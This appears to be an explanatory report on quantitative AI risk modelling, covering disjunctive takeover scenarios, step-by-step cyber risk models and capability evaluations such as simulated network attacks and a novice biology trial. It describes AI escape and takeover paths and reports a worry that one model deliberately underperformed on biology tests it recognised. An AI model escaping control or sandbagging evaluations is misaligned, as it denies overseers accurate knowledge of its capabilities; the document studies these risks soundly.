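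Suppose a story about AI catastrophe has four steps. The first has a probability of 50%, and the next three have probabilities of 40%, 40% and 25%, each assuming all the earlier steps happen. The probability of the whole story is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 2%. Naming the city where it starts would lower the probability further, although it might make the story more vivid and therefore more convincing.

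If there are ten independent routes, each with a probability of 2%, the probability that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

A critic who calls any one of the ten stories far-fetched is right, but their combined probability is still about one in five. This makes it hard to answer a demand for a plan. Any detailed plan will be improbable because of its details, but people who don't offer one seem to have nothing to describe.

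Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, writes that most discussion had assumed one scenario, in which a research group's artificial general intelligence becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Focusing on this scenario makes it easier to miss others, and critics can correctly object that it depends on many details, each of which makes it less likely. Sotala therefore looked for alternative paths to catastrophe, of the form "A or B or C".

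An AI system might not need to be superintelligent to cause a catastrophe if it had one "crucial capability" that could do major damage, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. It might not need to escape either, because its owners could release it to make money, out of desperation, or because they trusted it. It could also remain officially confined while a company followed all its advice. And it might act before it was sure of victory if it expected a rival AI system to act first.

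Sotala lists the options under five headings: how great an advantage the AI gains, how capable it is when it stops cooperating, where its capability comes from, how it becomes autonomous, and whether there is one AI or several. If the second heading has only two values, low and high, the list allows 2 × 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 648 combinations. Sotala describes four of them. In one, "the gradual takeover", companies and governments voluntarily hand over more and more functions to AI systems until they depend on them. In another, "the wars of the desperate AIs", many uncontrolled systems with crucial capabilities cause catastrophic damage before people contain them. The list includes "something else" among the crucial capabilities, so Sotala doesn't claim to have named them all.

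Many of the 648 combinations differ in only one feature, and some may not make sense, so it would be a mistake to treat them as 648 independent routes. Dividing a route with a probability of 2% into ten versions gives ten routes of about 0.2% each, and the total is still 2%. Routes can also overlap. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes four ways AI could gain a decisive advantage over humans and notes that they are not mutually exclusive. For example, AI systems that had gradually acquired a great deal of power might also find a way to become much more capable.

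The total for the same ten routes can therefore vary widely, depending on how the routes are related. Each route has a probability of 2% in every row of the table.

| How the ten routes are related | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two can both happen | 20% |
| Independent | 18.3% |
| All need a shared condition with a probability of 10%, and are independent once it holds | 8.9% |
| All happen together or not at all | 2% |

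In the third row, the shared condition might be that people lose control of a highly capable AI system. Each route then has a 20% chance of happening if the condition holds, and the total is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 8.9%. Adding more routes that need the same condition cannot raise the total above 10%.

Dependence also changes how much a defence helps. If the ten routes are independent, closing one reduces the total probability only from 18.3% to 16.6%. If they share the condition, halving its probability halves the total, from 8.9% to about 4.5%, even if no one knows which route would have followed.

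The same reasoning applies to lists of what has to go right. Soares argues that survival is a narrower target than catastrophe because it requires three things: the world must be in a state where somebody can use AI to make things go well, researchers must solve the technical problem of giving AI the right goals, and the organizations involved must behave sensibly. He puts the probability of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%, without counting misuse.

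Soares acknowledges that multiplying the probabilities of these conditions would make survival look too unlikely, because the conditions are correlated. A world that handles one of the problems well will probably handle the others well too. He therefore says that, however many problems he lists, his estimate of survival could not fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks this chance is small, partly because the US government responded so badly to Covid.

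In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues divide the same question in the opposite way. They start from an argument whose two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise fails, and they describe four ways this could happen. Technical barriers could stop AI from becoming so powerful, people could ban the research, the AI systems could have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable systems whose goals do.

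Suppose every condition on both lists independently has a 50% chance of holding. If survival requires all three of Soares's conditions, the probability of ruin is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. If any one of the four survival stories is enough, the probability of ruin is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. The first figure is 14 times the second, although both calculations give every condition the same probability. If the conditions on each list instead all hold or fail together, for example because they all depend on how competent governments turn out to be, the gap disappears and both lists give 50%.

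## Risk models that build scenarios from steps

Most attempts to put numbers on AI risk work at the level of the attack chain. The modeller takes one threat scenario, splits it into steps, estimates the probability of each step and multiplies the estimates together. This is the calculation that gave the four-step story about AI catastrophe a probability of 2%. For a chain of *n* steps,

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

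where each p is the probability that the attacker completes that step after completing all the earlier ones.

If a scenario has six steps and each has a probability of 0.8, the attacker's chance of success is 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26. At 0.9 per step, it is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. An AI system that raised every step from 0.8 to 0.9 would therefore roughly double the attacker's chance, although a test of any single step would show only a modest improvement. Multiplying the steps can also help the defender, because halving the probability of any one step halves the attacker's overall chance.

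The probability of each step should be estimated for attackers who have completed all the earlier ones, because some attackers are better than others. Suppose a plan has six steps, and half of the attackers complete each step with a probability of 0.95 and the other half with a probability of 0.65. The average is 0.8 at every step, and multiplying the averages gives 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26. The overall chance of success is actually (0.95⁶ + 0.65⁶) / 2 ≈ 0.41, so multiplying the averages underestimates the risk by about a third. The attackers who get through the early steps are mostly the skilled ones, so they do better than average at the later steps.

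The answer can also depend on how many steps the modeller chooses. If someone splits each of the six steps in two and gives all twelve a probability of 0.9, the result falls from 0.53 to 0.28, although the attack is the same. Each half-step should have about 0.95, but a person who thinks of 0.9 as "very likely" may well use it for both. In the car experiments, people gave a branch more weight when they saw it as two branches, but splitting a step can lower the overall probability because every extra factor reduces the product.

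### A method in six stages

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, built a general method around this arithmetic. Most of the team works at SaferAI, a research organization. They object that company frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, when the harm also depends on who attacks, whom they attack and how. Their method has six stages:

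1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds (itself a chain of steps), and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. So far these are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
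5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the range the experts consider plausible and calculates the total each time.

The expected harm in a year is the product of the four factors. For example, if 50 groups each make 4 attempts, 26% of the attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $52 million. If AI raises each of the four factors by a fifth, the expected harm rises to about $108 million, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. Someone who looked only at the success rate would see it go from 26% to 31%.

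A model of this kind can support a claim such as "if an AI system scores above X, we are 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". Regulators could compare that figure with a limit, as in aviation, where US rules require that the most serious failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A numerical prediction is also much easier to refute than a prediction that AI will help attackers "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the records show no change, the modellers have good reason to revisit their estimates.

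Murray and colleagues expect the method to work for cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They don't claim it works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Chin's scenario for gradual loss of control would probably fall outside the method too, because its harm also builds up over time.

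### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

To choose scenarios, Murray and colleagues describe each attack by its actor, its target and its vector (the type of attack). The actors come from a scale by RAND, the research organization behind the study of extinction scenarios. The scale runs from OC1, the efforts of amateur hackers, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets come from a government list of critical sectors. With five levels of actor and seven types of attack, there are 560 combinations, which implies sixteen sectors.

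Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, reduced the possibilities to nine. They merged the sectors into four groups and, with the help of cybersecurity experts, replaced the types of attack with fuller descriptions, because a type such as phishing is usually only one step of an attack. They then favoured scenarios that had been common in the past, and dropped unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and scenarios where they expected AI to give negligible uplift. The last column of the table shows how the estimated risk changed when attackers had the best AI of autumn 2025.

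| Attacker level | Scenario | Risk compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | deceptive messages to businesses | higher (the largest rise) |
| OC2 | data theft with purchased login details | higher |
| OC2 | breaking in to sell the access to others | higher |
| OC3 | flooding a service until it stops working | higher |
| OC3 | ransomware against a small company | higher |
| OC3 | ransomware against a large company | lower |
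| OC4 | sabotage of a small infrastructure facility | higher |
| OC4 | sabotage of a large infrastructure facility | higher |
| OC5 | espionage by a state | lower |

They chose the steps from the fourteen tactics then in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, keeping only those where failure would ruin the attack. The attacker has to succeed at every tactic that remains. This simplification ignores partial success and optional steps that improve the attacker's chances. If an attack uses the same tactic several times, the experts give one probability for all the uses together.

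They considered a more detailed alternative, an attack tree showing the routes an intruder could take through one typical computer network. They rejected it because one network can't represent the variety of real ones, there is little data about specific networks, and the experts would have had too many numbers to estimate. For more capable attackers, they sometimes avoided even the next level of ATT&CK, the techniques, because outsiders often don't know how such attackers get in.

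### Turning test scores into uplift

The cyber report uses two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid researchers to report. Murray and colleagues assigned one benchmark to each factor and chose five of its tasks, from easy to hard. For each task, the experts estimated the factor for attackers who had an AI system that could reliably solve that task but none harder.

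This takes a lot of work. One scenario, ransomware against a small company, had ten factors, so each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons and revise them after a discussion. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For all nine scenarios they also used simulated experts, which were copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5, each given a description of a different specialist. The results in the table come from the simulated experts, though one human expert reviewed their estimates for implausible values.

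In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The gap in total risk was larger still, with human experts expecting much bigger increases, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. If the human experts are right, the results for the other eight scenarios may be too low, but nobody knows whether the human experts are right. One of them gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently after overlooking the baseline.

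The main finding is that AI as of autumn 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and that an AI system able to solve every task in the benchmarks would increase it much further. In some scenarios AI mostly increased the number of attackers, and in others it mostly raised their chance of success or the damage they did. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

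Several things limit what can be concluded from the count of seven. Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so a majority of positive results is little evidence about cyberattacks in general. They also attribute the two decreases partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower ranges than the baseline. Cutting off the high values lowered the average even when the typical value hardly changed. The largest increase was for deceptive messages, but neither benchmark tests deception, so the simulated experts had to infer that ability from the AI system's performance on hacking puzzles and software flaws.

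The results for individual steps are also uncertain. The report's summary lists three tactics where AI helped most: Execution (running malicious code), Impact (doing the final damage) and Initial Access (getting in). The detailed results add Lateral Movement (spreading through the network) and Privilege Escalation (gaining more control over it), and the pattern varies by scenario. Murray and colleagues call all the figures illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They publish the figures so that other experts can specify which ones they disagree with.

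### How much one benchmark reveals

An earlier pilot study looked closely at a single step. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, described a scenario in which a criminal group breaks into a large American company. It had six components:

- the number of such groups
- the attempts each makes in a year
- the chance that a deceptive message gets them in
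- the chance that they develop and deploy working malicious software
- the chance that they then achieve their aims
- the damage

The study covered only the fourth component. Professional forecasters had estimated its probability without AI at 25%. Cybersecurity experts then saw five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. They estimated that the AI models available in early 2025 raised the probability to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

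If nothing else in the scenario changed, the expected harm would rise in the same proportion, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 with the models of early 2025 and 1.6 to 2.6 with the stronger model. But other components probably would change. An AI system that solves hard programming puzzles may also write convincing messages, and cheap help might attract more groups. The estimates also assume that the group can get past the model's safeguards, which is a separate probability. Five tasks from one benchmark informed only part of one of the six components.

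Even for this component, the experts, who worked in two groups, disagreed about what the test results meant. One group thought that many criminals have limited technical skill and would gain a lot from a system that could solve hard puzzles. The other thought that the puzzles are tidy, isolated problems, while real malicious software requires handling many connected ones. For the fourth task, three experts in the first group settled on 55–60%, and the two in the second group on 33%.

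Murray and colleagues had invited twenty people, but some declined or left early and two misread the question, leaving these five. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the disagreement is informative. More puzzles would not have settled it, because both groups already accepted that the AI system could solve the puzzles. They needed evidence about how much such a system helps real people do the real task.

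### Kinds of attack nobody has seen

Choosing scenarios based on what has been common in the past makes them easier to estimate, since incident reports and average losses are available, but the list is then unlikely to include an entirely new kind of attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias in the methodology paper. They repeat other experts' suggestion that AI might produce attacks in which everything is new, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a computer worm that itself uses AI. They think the bias may be justified because their models look only twelve months ahead, and new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over that period.

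This is a reasonable guess for ordinary cybercrime, which causes steady losses every year. It is less convincing for catastrophes, because rare attacks can account for most of the expected harm. A thousand ordinary attacks that cost $1 million each do $1 billion of damage, which equals the expected damage from a 1% chance of one $100 billion attack. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme outcomes separately, since their method probably underestimates them.

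The models also leave out unknown ways of carrying out a known step. If an attacker can complete a step in several independent ways, modellers combine the probabilities with the formula for an "or" gate in a fault tree. They normally add a "leak" term for ways they haven't listed. Murray and colleagues say that this term is important, but they set it to zero to keep their first models simple, which is equivalent to including an "other" category and giving it a probability of zero.

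They describe their method at one point as "designed to exhaustively map out all possible risk scenarios". Later in the paper they explain, more accurately, that they had to give up breadth for depth because experts can estimate only detailed scenarios, and that they can't offer a figure for total risk.

### Starting from the AI system

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to avoid depending on a few familiar scenarios. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear plants and spacecraft, tracing how failures could lead to an accident and estimating how likely each sequence is. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that the method doesn't transfer easily to AI because nobody can divide a neural network into parts and combine their failure rates, as engineers can with a power grid, and because an AI system might find new ways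 to fail. They compare assessing an AI system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

Their framework therefore starts with a taxonomy of the AI system's "aspects", which include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and its affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do). The taxonomy has five levels of detail and aims for broad coverage only in the top three. The entries in the bottom two are examples. Assessors then trace how each aspect could lead to harm in society, and work backwards from possible harms to the aspects that would enable them.

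*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the framework as a way to examine how each aspect could act as a bottleneck, how aspects interact, and how both competence and incompetence could be dangerous. In a chain of steps, a bottleneck is a step that holds back the whole attack. If five steps each have a 0.9 probability of success and the sixth has 0.05, the attacker's chance is about 3%. If AI made the five easy steps certain, the chance would rise only to 5%, but if it raised the hard step to 0.9, the chance would be 53%. A developer that knows which capability would remove the bottleneck can watch for it, whatever the attacker does at the other steps.

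The analysis of interactions looks at aspects in pairs. Two capabilities might each be harmless alone but dangerous together, such as finding a company's weaknesses and acting on them without supervision. Checking pairs is manageable, since a list of 50 aspects has 1,225 of them. But the same list has 19,600 groups of three, and Wisakanto and colleagues say that risks often arise from interactions of two or more capabilities. As with the museum's options, a check of every pair could miss a combination of three, or one that involves an aspect nobody has listed.

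Under the framework, assessors choose a probability band rather than an exact figure, and record their evidence and assumptions. A band may span a factor of ten or more, such as between one in 1,000 and one in 100. For risks nobody has thought of, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer in the estimate. The size of this buffer is arbitrary, but it is probably closer to the truth than zero.

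Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming. The complaint is fair, since someone still has to decide which of the many pathways to examine in depth. Analysts could use the taxonomy to find scenarios, then use step-by-step models to estimate the risk from the most worrying ones.

### What a partial set of scenarios can support

The paper by Jackson and colleagues came out of a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Malcolm Murray and Anna Katariina Wisakanto co-wrote it, and some of its criticisms apply to their own methods.

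The workshop concluded that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. Even for cyberattacks, there is no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. This is even harder to judge for loss of control, because there are no past cases to compare with.

A lower bound on expected harm can show only that a system exceeds a risk limit. Suppose a regulator will accept an expected harm of up to $100 million a year. If nine modelled scenarios add up to $150 million, the system fails, whatever scenarios the modellers missed. If they add up to $40 million, the regulator can't conclude that the system passes, because the missing scenarios might add $10 million or $500 million. In the notation of the first section, the models estimate the p terms and leave out r. Even the conclusion that the system fails assumes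 that the nine estimates are not too high and don't count the same harm twice.

Jackson and colleagues similarly consider lower bounds adequate for deciding which defences to build first, but less suitable for setting thresholds or showing that a system is safe. They recommend using several models with different assumptions instead of looking for one best model. Two models may give very different figures for annual damage but rank three defences in the same order, which is reassuring for someone who only has to choose a defence. That agreement would be weaker evidence for the ranking if both models left out the same scenarios.

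Cybersecurity also has a shared catalogue of steps, ATT&CK, so Murray and colleagues could use steps that other specialists already recognize. The workshop found no equivalent for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, for manipulation or for loss of control. Modellers in those fields have to define their own steps, so two teams may produce figures for the same scenario that can't be compared. Catalogues also go out of date. For example, MITRE has since split one of the fourteen tactics in the cyber report into two.

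### Coarse models and fine models

How finely to divide a scenario is disputed, and Murray and colleagues give arguments on both sides. Small steps are easier to think about, because an expert who estimates a whole attack at once must weigh many considerations. A model with small steps can show which step is the bottleneck and where better evidence would reduce the uncertainty most. It also fits the available tests, since most benchmarks measure narrow skills.

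On the other hand, an expert who estimates the chance that a state will get into a network can draw on a general impression of how often states succeed by any means, while a model that lists the ways in will miss some of them. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms when they estimate small steps, so the probability obtained by multiplying their estimates may not describe any single attack that could happen.

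Workshop participants were also sceptical of detailed models because the data is poor. Each new number needs evidence, and so do the relations between the numbers. Five factors form 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten factors form 45. Most current models assume that the factors are independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Ignoring this can cause large errors, as the example of skilled and unskilled attackers showed. Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail may then give a false sense of accuracy.

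On balance, coarse models seem better for estimating total risk, and fine models for deciding what to do about a particular scenario. A fine model can identify the weakest step even if its final figure is wrong by a factor of five, as long as the errors don't change which step is weakest. But an error that large would matter a great deal to a regulator enforcing a fixed limit on risk.

Murray and colleagues compromise by splitting a step only until an expert can estimate it, and leaving it whole if there is data on how often attackers succeed but not on how they do it. Modellers could also estimate a step both whole and split, then compare the results. Suppose experts think an attacker has a 50% chance overall of getting into a network, but the listed ways in give a combined chance of only 35%. Unlisted ways in would then need about a 23% chance of success to make up the difference, since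 1 − 0.65 × 0.77 ≈ 0.5. The modeller could use 23% as a starting value for the leak term. It might be too low, since people tend to underestimate what is missing from a list, and the experts' overall judgement might be wrong.

Fine-grained models are also easier to check. There is no record of AI catastrophes to test a model against, but researchers can test some of its steps. Jackson and colleagues suggest running randomized trials in which novices attempt one part of a task with or without an AI system, and comparing the results with the model's estimate for that step. In cybersecurity, some predictions can also be checked against real attacks. Murray and colleagues use one of their models to predict that each ransomware group will make substantially more attacks of a certain type once AI systems can solve every task in BountyBench, and they expect the increase to be large enough for security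 companies to notice.

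## What tests of AI capabilities show at each level

Much of the evidence for the probabilities in a step-by-step AI risk model comes from capability evaluations. Developers usually report the results by harm category, such as biology or cyber. These categories are too broad to test directly, so testers set a particular question, task or simulated attack.

The heading of a test category can be much broader than the tests under it. A system card describes how a developer tested a new model and which safeguards it added. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", including questions about laboratory troubleshooting and tasks that involve predicting how certain proteins behave. None of the eight titles includes the word "chemical". OpenAI may have good reasons to concentrate on biology, but the scores would be much weaker evidence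 about chemical weapons than the heading suggests.

### Four kinds of test

Current tests fall into four kinds, which cover different amounts of an attack.

| Kind of test | Example | What it samples | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | explain what went wrong in an experiment | what a model knows about a step | whether anyone could use the answer |
| Single tasks | find a weakness in one program | whether a model can do one step in one setting | joining the steps together |
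| Whole chains | take over a simulated company network | one chain against one target | other chains and targets, and often human defenders |
| Trials with people | novices do laboratory work with or without AI | how much AI helps one kind of person | other kinds of people, and later models |

Only trials with people measure uplift directly, because they include a comparison group without AI. The other tests measure what a model can do by itself, so someone still has to judge how much that would help an attacker.

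Knowledge questions are easy to run, but a model may have read the answers during training. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test that avoids this problem. The model reads the background to an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so each result makes up nearly 5% of the test.

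The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a suite of 95 cybersecurity problems for testing single tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI grades the problems by difficulty, from those that suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security to those that need an expert.

Tests of whole attack chains suit cybersecurity because testers can build a simulated network, called a cyber range, and let a model attack it without harming anyone. Biology is harder to simulate. Turner describes an exploratory test of how much of a laboratory workflow one model could carry out alone, but the laboratory was simulated and the organisms were harmless. The test could not show whether the model's instructions would work in a real laboratory.

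### What a result rules in or out

An attacker can cause a given kind of harm if there is at least one plan in which the attacker can complete every step. Successes and failures in tests therefore support very different conclusions:

- **A completed plan** shows that the category is reachable, at least for the attacker, target and conditions in the test.
- **A failed plan** shows little about other plans.
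- **A failed step** rules out every plan that needs the step, if the attacker can't buy it, skip it or get a person to do it.

Suppose a test shows that the museum thief can't open the staff entrance, one of the eight ways in. That rules out 960 of the 7,680 plans. To rule out every plan, tests would have to show that the thief fails at all eight. Even then, the thief could pay a burglar to get in or persuade an employee to bring the painting out. Most tests cover only one way of doing a step, so a failure usually rules out that option but not the step.

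A model that fails a few test runs may still succeed occasionally. If it fails all ten runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 26%. An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Low success rates matter most when attempts take little time or money and failures don't expose the attacker.

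When a model fails a test, the testers may not have drawn out its full ability. More computing, better tools or expert guidance might have produced a success. AISI limits each of its single tasks to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) so that it can compare models over time, and says that its results therefore understate what the best models can do. On AISI's simulated networks, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that results kept improving as computing increased, with no plateau.

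A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor. Some of its biology scores also fell slightly. thezvi worries that the model underperformed on purpose, but admits that this worry is based more on a general concern about such behaviour than on these scores.

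Successes can mislead too, usually because the test was easier than the real thing. The best-documented chain tests have had both problems.

### A 32-step simulated attack

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack on this network by an AI model. Mythos Preview, made by Anthropic, finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

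The average of 16 steps doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 was unlucky or unable to finish. If all the steps were equally hard and each run ended at the first failure, a model with that average would finish about one run in five, and ten runs without a finish would happen about 9% of the time. If the steps differ in difficulty, the model might instead have got stuck at the same obstacle every time, and would have gone on failing. A record of where each run stopped could show which happened.

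Scores on single tasks did not show which models could finish the 32-step chain. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% of AISI's expert-level single tasks, according to Digital Watch, but had not completed the chain. Long chains require much more reliability than single tasks. If the steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 3 runs in 10 would require a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and finishing 6 in 10 would require about 98.4%. Testers looking at a single step would need hundreds of attempts to detect that difference.

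The results changed within weeks. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, compared with the 2 of 10 Digital Watch had reported earlier.

A second simulation, Cooling Tower, represents an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came first. A month later, the newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs.

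By December 2026 AISI had a harder simulation, which its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way to break in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so an attacker with the same access could afford many attempts.

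This shows that an AI system can take over a well-secured network by itself under the test's conditions, which favoured the models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models more access than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. He did think it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without help.

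The Last Ones also started after the attacker had gained access to the network, so neither simulation properly tested the first step of a real intrusion. This omission offers limited reassurance, because attackers can buy access. One of the nine scenarios in the cyber risk models of Murray and colleagues is a criminal group that breaks into networks to sell access to others.

A completed attack chain also shows only that an AI could cause harm on the scale of that attack. Zero Energy represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, and taking over its network would be a serious crime but not a catastrophe.

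### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested people instead of models. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models had no safety filters, and nobody taught the participants how to do the work.

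Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore about equally compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

The trial was too small for such a difficult sequence. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there was none.

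The results look better for AI at the level of steps. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the control group succeeded. These 21 results aren't independent, because anyone who drops out at an early step is also missing from the later ones, so an early lead carries over. Pooling the tasks in a statistical model gave an estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than the comparison they had planned.

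The average gain per task is a poor guide to the gain for a sequence of tasks. Multiplying a gain of 1.4 across three tasks would give 2.7, but the same statistical model estimated a gain of only 1.32 for the whole core sequence. This is probably partly because the model allows for differences in ability between participants, and because AI helped with some tasks more than others.

Mid-2025 models probably helped the novices in this trial a little, and probably did not multiply their success at a typical task by more than about 2.6. The headlines "AI gives novices no advantage" and "AI makes novices 40% more successful" would both be based on real numbers, but they would be less fair summaries.

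Knowledge tests would have suggested a larger benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues note that the best models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, but on one task the models often gave participants wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A novice may not know which question to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, and some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

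The trial tested only part of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they never joined the tasks into one continuous process. They were novices working alone, so their failures don't rule out plans in which a trained person does the difficult part. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since models and tools have improved since 2025.

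### A few whole plans or many steps

Testers with a limited budget have to choose between trying a few complete plans and testing many separate steps. In the museum, 31 tests would try every option once, while 31 complete thefts would cover only 0.4% of the plans. Each failed option would rule out hundreds of plans, so testing steps is the more efficient way to find out what an attacker can't do.

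Testing each step of an attack separately doesn't show whether an attacker can join the steps. *CyScenarioBench*, from the security company Irregular, reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. It concludes that testing only single tasks underestimates the risk. But the failures it describes would make such tests overestimate it, because a model that can't join the steps is less dangerous by itself than its task scores suggest. Single tasks would underestimate the risk if a model could get around a step it had failed, which only a test of the whole chain would reveal.

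Single tasks can also become too easy to be informative. The newer Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest problems in AISI's suite every time, even with the limit on tokens, so AISI could no longer measure the upper limit of the model's ability. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* recommends both testing whole scenarios and writing harder single tasks, which seems right.

Chain tests have the opposite problem, because testers learn nothing about the steps after the point where the model stopped. Cooling Tower could not measure skill with industrial systems until a model reached them. Testers can fix this by starting some runs further along. According to Mathur, AISI plans something similar for the next version of Zero Energy, which will have one starting position outside the network and one inside.

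In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a way to combine the approaches. They argue that testers should examine the whole attack chain and look for parts that existing evaluations miss. A developer with a hundred tests of one step and none of the next would then see the gap before anyone assumed the scores covered the whole category.

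Neither approach will find plans that depend on something outside the test. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that used progress a different model had already made on the same target, saving time and money. Testing the models one at a time could have missed this. RAND also recommends adding active defenders to cyber tests, which would make it harder to mistake success against an unguarded network for success against a real one.

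### From failed tasks to a safe category

A developer whose model fails every task in a harm category may want to conclude that the category is safe. This is a form of the coverage argument, so it works only if all attack plans in the category share a step that the model can't help with. Specialists in the field have to identify that step, because a test can't show which steps all plans share.

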